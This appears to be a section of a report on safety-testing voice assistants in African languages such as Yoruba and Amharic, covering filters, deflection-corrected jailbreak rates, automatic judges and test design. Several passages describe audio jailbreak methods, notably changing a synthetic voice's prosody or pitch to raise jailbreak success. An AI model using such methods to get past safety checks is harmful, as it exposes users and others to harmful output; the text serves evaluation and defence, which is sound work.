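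Transcripts are safer in this respect, but they aren't anonymous. A request to a banking assistant may contain names, amounts and account numbers. Fifteen seconds of uncompressed speech at the quality Roblox's classifier expects takes up about 480,000 bytes, while a transcript takes up a few hundred, so transcripts are easy to keep for years and search. If a transcript wrongly records that a woman wanted to sell her husband, and the company has deleted the recording, she can't prove what she said.

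A developer could keep the recording only when a filter flags it, delete it once the time for an appeal has passed, and let only a few people listen to it. The strictest alternative is to run an audio classifier on the user's phone and store only its score. This protects privacy best but leaves a wrongly blocked user with no evidence.

Ranjan and colleagues advise developers to get permission before recording or analysing speech, to tell users that the system may monitor them, and to log every decision with the classifier's score. They also want a person to make serious decisions such as suspending an account. For users who can't read, the notice and the request for permission would have to be spoken, in a language they understand.

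### When the two filters disagree

A system with a text filter and an audio filter for the same language can treat their disagreements as a warning. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 Yoruba requests are harmful. The text filter catches 35% of them and the audio filter 60%, as in the calculation above, and each also flags 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Action | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
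|---|---|---|
| Act if both filters flag the request | 21 | 1 |
| Act if either filter flags it | 74 | 197 |

Blocking a request only when both filters flag it would hardly ever affect an innocent user, but it would miss most harmful requests. Blocking it when either filter flags it would catch far more, but it would also raise nearly 200 false alarms. A voice-message platform could act automatically when both filters flag a clip and send the 249 clips flagged by only one filter to a person. At 15 seconds each, those clips would take about an hour to hear once, and about one in five would be harmful.

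In practice, a transcript filter and an audio filter would make some of the same mistakes. Noise can affect both, and an audio filter trained on automatic transcripts may have learned the recogniser's errors. The filters would then disagree less often, and a reviewer would never hear some of the requests that both got wrong. Training the audio filter on labels from people who listened to the recordings would make its judgement more independent.

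The reviewer has to know the language well, and preferably the speaker's dialect, since an outsider could make the same mistake as the recogniser. Playing the recording before showing the transcript may also help, because a person who has just read "husband" is more likely to hear it.

Human review is too slow for a live assistant, but the assistant can ask the user what they meant. It could ask in Yoruba, "Do you want to sell a car?", using a word for "car" that doesn't sound like "husband". An honest seller only has to say yes. Someone with a harmful request could also say yes, but they would get only advice on selling a car if the assistant keeps to the confirmed meaning.

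## What safety tests of speech systems can miss

A voice assistant that misunderstands a harmful request usually gives a harmless answer, and many safety tests count that answer as a success. This scoring mistake matters most in languages that models often misunderstand, such as Yoruba and Amharic.

### Leaving out the deflections

In typed tests by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, refused 56.3% of harmful requests in English but only 17.8% in African languages, while its deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Comparing compliance rates alone would hide this change, because the model complied with 39.9% of the requests in English and 38.1% in African languages.

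One correction is to leave out the deflections and look only at answers that comply or refuse:

corrected compliance = jailbreak success / (jailbreak success + refusal)

For GPT-3.5, this gives 39.9 / (39.9 + 56.3), or 41%, in English and 38.1 / (38.1 + 17.8), or 68%, in the African languages. The same calculation for some of the other models gives these results, in percent:

| Model | Jailbreak success, English | Jailbreak success, African languages | Corrected, English | Corrected, African languages |
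|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 41.5 | 68.2 |
| Grok-3 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 40.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

After the correction, twelve of the 16 models comply more often in the African languages than in English, up from ten. Claude Opus 4.8 still looks safer in the African languages, so the correction doesn't make every model look worse.

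The calculation assumes that a deflection means the model misunderstood. That is doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which deflected 21.9% of the requests even in English. GPT-4.1 classified the answers under instructions to count any "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive response" as a deflection, so a vague answer would count even if the model had understood the request.

The correction also assumes that the model would have treated the deflected requests like the others if it had understood them. Requests that mix English with an African language allow a rough check, because the English helped both GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro understand them. Deflections fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 51 for Gemini. If the models had complied with the newly understood requests at the corrected rate, jailbreak success would have risen by about six points for GPT-3.5 and three for Gemini. Instead, it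 rose by 0.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 24 for Gemini. The English words may have affected refusals in other ways too, but the correction is clearly too crude to predict what a model will do once it understands more requests.

It is safer to report Gemini's compliance rate in the African languages as a range, from 2.4% if it would have complied with none of the deflected requests to 46.4% if it would have complied with all of them.

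### What better recognition could do

Spoken tests have the same problem. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of the eight models that Savoldi and colleagues tested, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident. The share was 8% in English and 16% in German.

A voice assistant might misunderstand more often than this, because its users don't normally type part of the request. The 9.9% is also uncertain, because it relies on GPT-5.5 to identify answers that don't fit the request. Only nine of the 250 answers that people checked were unrelated to the request, too few to show how reliably GPT-5.5 identifies them.

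Better speech recognition could remove this accidental protection. If a model complied with a fifth of the harmful Yoruba requests it understood, and a new encoder let it understand 90 out of 100 instead of 50, its harmful answers would rise from 10 to 18.

This is an inference, since none of the spoken tests described here compares the same system before and after such an upgrade. The closest evidence comes from typed requests in Amharic. A newer version of Grok deflected fewer of these requests than an earlier version did, but it refused more and also gave more harmful answers.

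Better recognition could also make a model safer. If the old encoder often missed the word that showed a request was harmful, the new one might halve the model's compliance rate on the requests it understands. The number of harmful answers would then fall from ten to nine. Developers therefore need to repeat the safety test after improving recognition, even if the language model and its filters stay the same. Keeping recognition poor would be a bad safeguard in any case, because the model would also misunderstand harmless requests.

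Misunderstanding can also look like refusal. *SpeechJBB* counts an empty answer as a refusal, following the rules of the written test it is based on, but in a speech system an empty answer might mean that the software detected no speech. SALMONN, the older research model that could barely transcribe speech, refused most harmless requests too. Separating deflections from refusals would not reveal either problem, so a test also needs harmless requests and some direct check of what the model heard.

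### Can an automatic judge read the answers?

Tests like these produce thousands of answers, and researchers usually have another language model classify them. To check GPT-4.1's work, Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to label answers from five models to the same 50 harmful requests. The majority label counted as correct. These are the results, in percent, with the correction for deflection in the last column:

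| Language | GPT-4.1 agrees with native speakers | Harmful | Refused | Deflected | Corrected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8 | 29.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 32 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 9.6 | 53 |
| Chichewa | 66.1 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 22.0 | 53 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 34.4 | 26.8 | 38.8 | 56 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 51.2 | 45 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 63.2 | 59 |

When deflections are excluded, Amharic has the highest compliance rate of the six languages and Swahili has the lowest. Amharic's rate is based on only about 90 answers, but the difference from Swahili is large. Amharic would look like the safest language by jailbreak success alone, because it has the lowest share of harmful answers.

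The judge, GPT-4.1, is least reliable in the languages where models deflect most, and its errors may make models look safer than they are. Over the whole test, it classified an average of 66% of these five models' answers in African languages as refusals and 18% as harmful. In the sample they reviewed, the native speakers classified 35% as refusals and 33% as harmful.

The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the 50 requests may be harder to refuse than the rest. GPT-4.1 and the native speakers disagreed on 28% of GPT-5.2's answers, which is too few to explain the whole gap of 31 percentage points in its refusals, so the choice of requests must explain some of it. But if GPT-4.1 often mistakes other answers for refusals, the typed results for African languages understate the risk.

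Newer judges did only slightly better than GPT-4.1, which agreed with the native speakers on 65.1% of answers. Gemini 3.5 agreed on 69.5% and Claude Opus 5 on 68.2%. For 14% of the Amharic answers, the three native speakers each chose a different label. Akinode and colleagues left these answers out when they calculated agreement, so the 57% for Amharic doesn't include the most ambiguous cases.

In *SpeechJBB*, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 85.0% of 180 answers, almost as often as the two people agreed with each other (86.7%). European languages are easier for GPT-4.1, and the researchers also gave it translations of each request. In the African test, it received the request only in the African language, while the native speakers could read the English original, which may explain some of their disagreements with GPT-4.1. Giving it the English original would be an easy improvement, though it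 would still have to understand an answer in Igbo or Amharic.

The 85% also does not cover answers to requests in French or Spanish, because both people who checked the answers were native speakers of English, German and Italian.

Savoldi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge spoken requests from automatic transcripts, because models that judge the sound directly currently do worse. GPT-5.5 recognised two thirds of the unsafe answers in English but only half of those in Italian. With 50 checked answers per language, this difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the models' safety gap between English and Italian is wider than the published figures show.

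Judging answers from transcripts is reasonable in languages that recognisers handle well, but in Yoruba it could distort the results in two ways. Suppose a person asks for help selling an *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") and the recogniser writes *ọkọ* ("husband"). If the model correctly explains how to sell a car, the judge may conclude that it misunderstood. If the model makes the same mistake as the recogniser, its answer fits the transcript and the judge concludes that it understood. Shared mistakes are quite likely because many speech models use parts of Whisper, the recogniser that produced the transcripts for this test.

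When volunteers read prepared requests aloud, researchers can avoid this by giving the judge the prepared text. For spontaneous speech, a native speaker has to write the transcript.

### Synthetic and human voices

Synthetic speech is cheap to produce, and nobody has to read harmful requests aloud. It also makes comparisons easier, since a synthesiser can read every request in the same voice. But synthetic recordings contain few of the hesitations, overlapping voices and background noises that make real speech hard to recognise.

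Some evidence suggests that synthetic voices can stand in for human ones in English. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* found that changing how a synthetic voice delivered a request, without changing the words, could greatly increase jailbreak success. Three people then recorded 20 of the requests in two of the deliveries, and their success rates were within two percentage points of the synthetic voices'. The close match may be partly luck, because the human recordings covered only a fifth of the requests.

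Accents are hard to imitate with synthetic voices. Savoldi and colleagues found weaker accent effects with human recordings than an earlier test had reported for synthetic voices, though added reverberation may explain much of that difference. In any case, tests that use a synthetic Kenyan accent are a poor basis for judging how well a system serves Kenyans.

Researchers also need to check that the synthetic speech is correct. For *SpeechJBB*, native speakers checked the recordings, and a recogniser transcribed the single-language ones with word error rates between 2% and 7%. The automatic check would be of little use in Yoruba with a recogniser that normally gets 27% of words wrong. When a word is transcribed incorrectly, the synthesiser may have used the wrong tone or the recogniser may have mistranscribed the right one, and only a native speaker can tell which happened.

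Human recordings avoid these problems but are difficult to collect. Most of the volunteers for Savoldi and colleagues' test, RedVox, were comfortable writing harmful requests and even publishing them. But in a questionnaire, 56% said that saying harmful words aloud made them feel more responsible for the content than writing them did, and another 23% said it probably did. Some also had trouble finding a private place to record.

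Half of the volunteers withheld their recordings from publication, but excluding those recordings barely changed the models' overall safety ranking. Losing half of the volunteers would weaken a Yoruba test with only eight much more.

Nearly half of the volunteers wanted software to disguise their voices so that they would not be recognised. Such software often changes the pitch, which distinguishes words in a tonal language, so it needs to be used with care. Savoldi and colleagues also suggest a testing platform, which they had no money to build. Developers would submit their models to the platform, so the recordings would never have to leave it.

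### When a change of pitch changes the words

Audio jailbreak tests often alter a recording's pitch to check whether a model still refuses. The tests rely on the assumption that the words stay the same. This is nearly always true in English, but in a tonal language it depends on how the pitch changes.

Some tests raise or lower a whole recording by a fixed number of semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano. A shift of *s* semitones multiplies every frequency by the same factor:

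new frequency = old frequency × 2^(s/12)

For four semitones, the factor is about 1.26. Other tests cut the recording into equal parts and raise each part more than the one before, to imitate rising intonation. Suppose a woman says *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") with a mid tone at 200 hertz and a low tone at 160:

| Edit | First vowel | Second vowel | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 Hz | 160 Hz | *ọkọ̀*, "vehicle" |
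| Whole word raised by four semitones | 252 Hz | 202 Hz | *ọkọ̀*, "vehicle" |
| Only the second vowel raised by four semitones | 200 Hz | 202 Hz | close to *ọkọ*, "husband" |

Raising the pitch of the whole word keeps the ratio between the two vowels at 1.25, so a listener still hears a mid tone followed by a low one. Raising only the second vowel produces something close to two mid tones. The example is simplified, since a low tone at the end of a Yoruba word also falls during the vowel, and the edited word might just sound strange. The equal parts also don't line up with syllables, so a cut could fall in the middle of a vowel and turn a level tone into a jump.

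Even a uniform shift in pitch could make a one-word recording harder to understand, since one word gives a listener little idea of the speaker's usual range. Whispered speech has no fundamental frequency, because the vocal folds don't vibrate. Listeners can still use the length and loudness of each syllable, but a model trained on ordinary speech may not have learned to.

An edit that changes a word can make a model seem safer or less safe than it is. A harmful request might turn into nonsense, and the model would seem safe because it deflected. Or the request might become harmless, and a judge who knows only the original wording might count a helpful answer as a jailbreak.

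Researchers normally use a speech recogniser to catch damaged recordings. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, for example, excluded three of its 100 English requests because their transcripts had word error rates of 5% or more. The same check could fail in Yoruba, because a recogniser that leaves out accents and dots writes *oko* for both "vehicle" and "husband". The word error rate would be zero even if editing the recording had changed one word into the other.

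It would be better to ask native speakers to say each request calmly, angrily or in a hurry than to edit recordings with software. An angry Yoruba speaker may use a wider range of pitch but will normally keep the tones distinct, whereas editing software has no information about which syllables carry which tones. A second native speaker who hasn't read the request can then write down what they hear.

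### Designing a better test

Native speakers should write the requests for a safety test in spoken Yoruba, because translated requests miss local scams and threats. At least 20 people from different regions and age groups should record the requests, so that no single voice has much influence on the result. Volunteers should be able to skip any request and to decide separately whether to allow their recordings to be published.

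Each model would then receive every request in several matched forms, in separate conversations:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Typed with accents and typed without them | The effect of leaving out tone marks |
| Typed with accents and an automatic transcript of the recording | The effect of recognition errors |
| Typed with accents and spoken | The full effect of speech on an audio-native model |

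After each request, the researchers would open a new conversation, present the request again in the same form and ask the model what it was about. For the car seller, they could ask whether the speaker wants to sell a vehicle, a husband, a hoe or a farm. This works even when the model refused the original request in a few words, but a guess would be right a quarter of the time, so each request needs two or three such questions. Some models may refuse to answer questions about a harmful request. For those models, the researchers could put the same important words into a harmless request.

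Some of the harmless requests should differ from a harmful request only in tone. A model that refuses both may be overcautious or may fail to detect the difference, and the comprehension questions would help show which.

With the original text and recording in front of them, native speakers would classify each answer to a harmful request as a refusal, compliance or deflection, and record empty answers separately. For harmless requests, they would note whether the model helped, refused or answered a different question. An automatic judge could do some of this work in languages where it agrees with native speakers about as often as they agree with each other.

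The main result would be the share of understood requests that the model complied with. To compare speech with text fairly, the researchers should use only the requests the model understood in both forms. Otherwise the spoken results might cover mostly short, simple requests.

A test needs more spoken requests if the model misunderstands some of them. By the standard formula for two independent groups, researchers need roughly 200 understood harmful requests in each form, spoken and written, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 20%. If the model understands only half of the spoken requests, they need about 400 spoken requests.

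Adding 200 harmless requests would bring the typed and spoken versions to 1,200 answers per model. Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers 20 cents for each answer they labelled. At that rate, three labels per answer would cost $720 per model, though people who also listen to recordings should earn more. The automatic transcripts and the versions without accents would double the number of answers, and the people who write and record the requests would also need to be paid.
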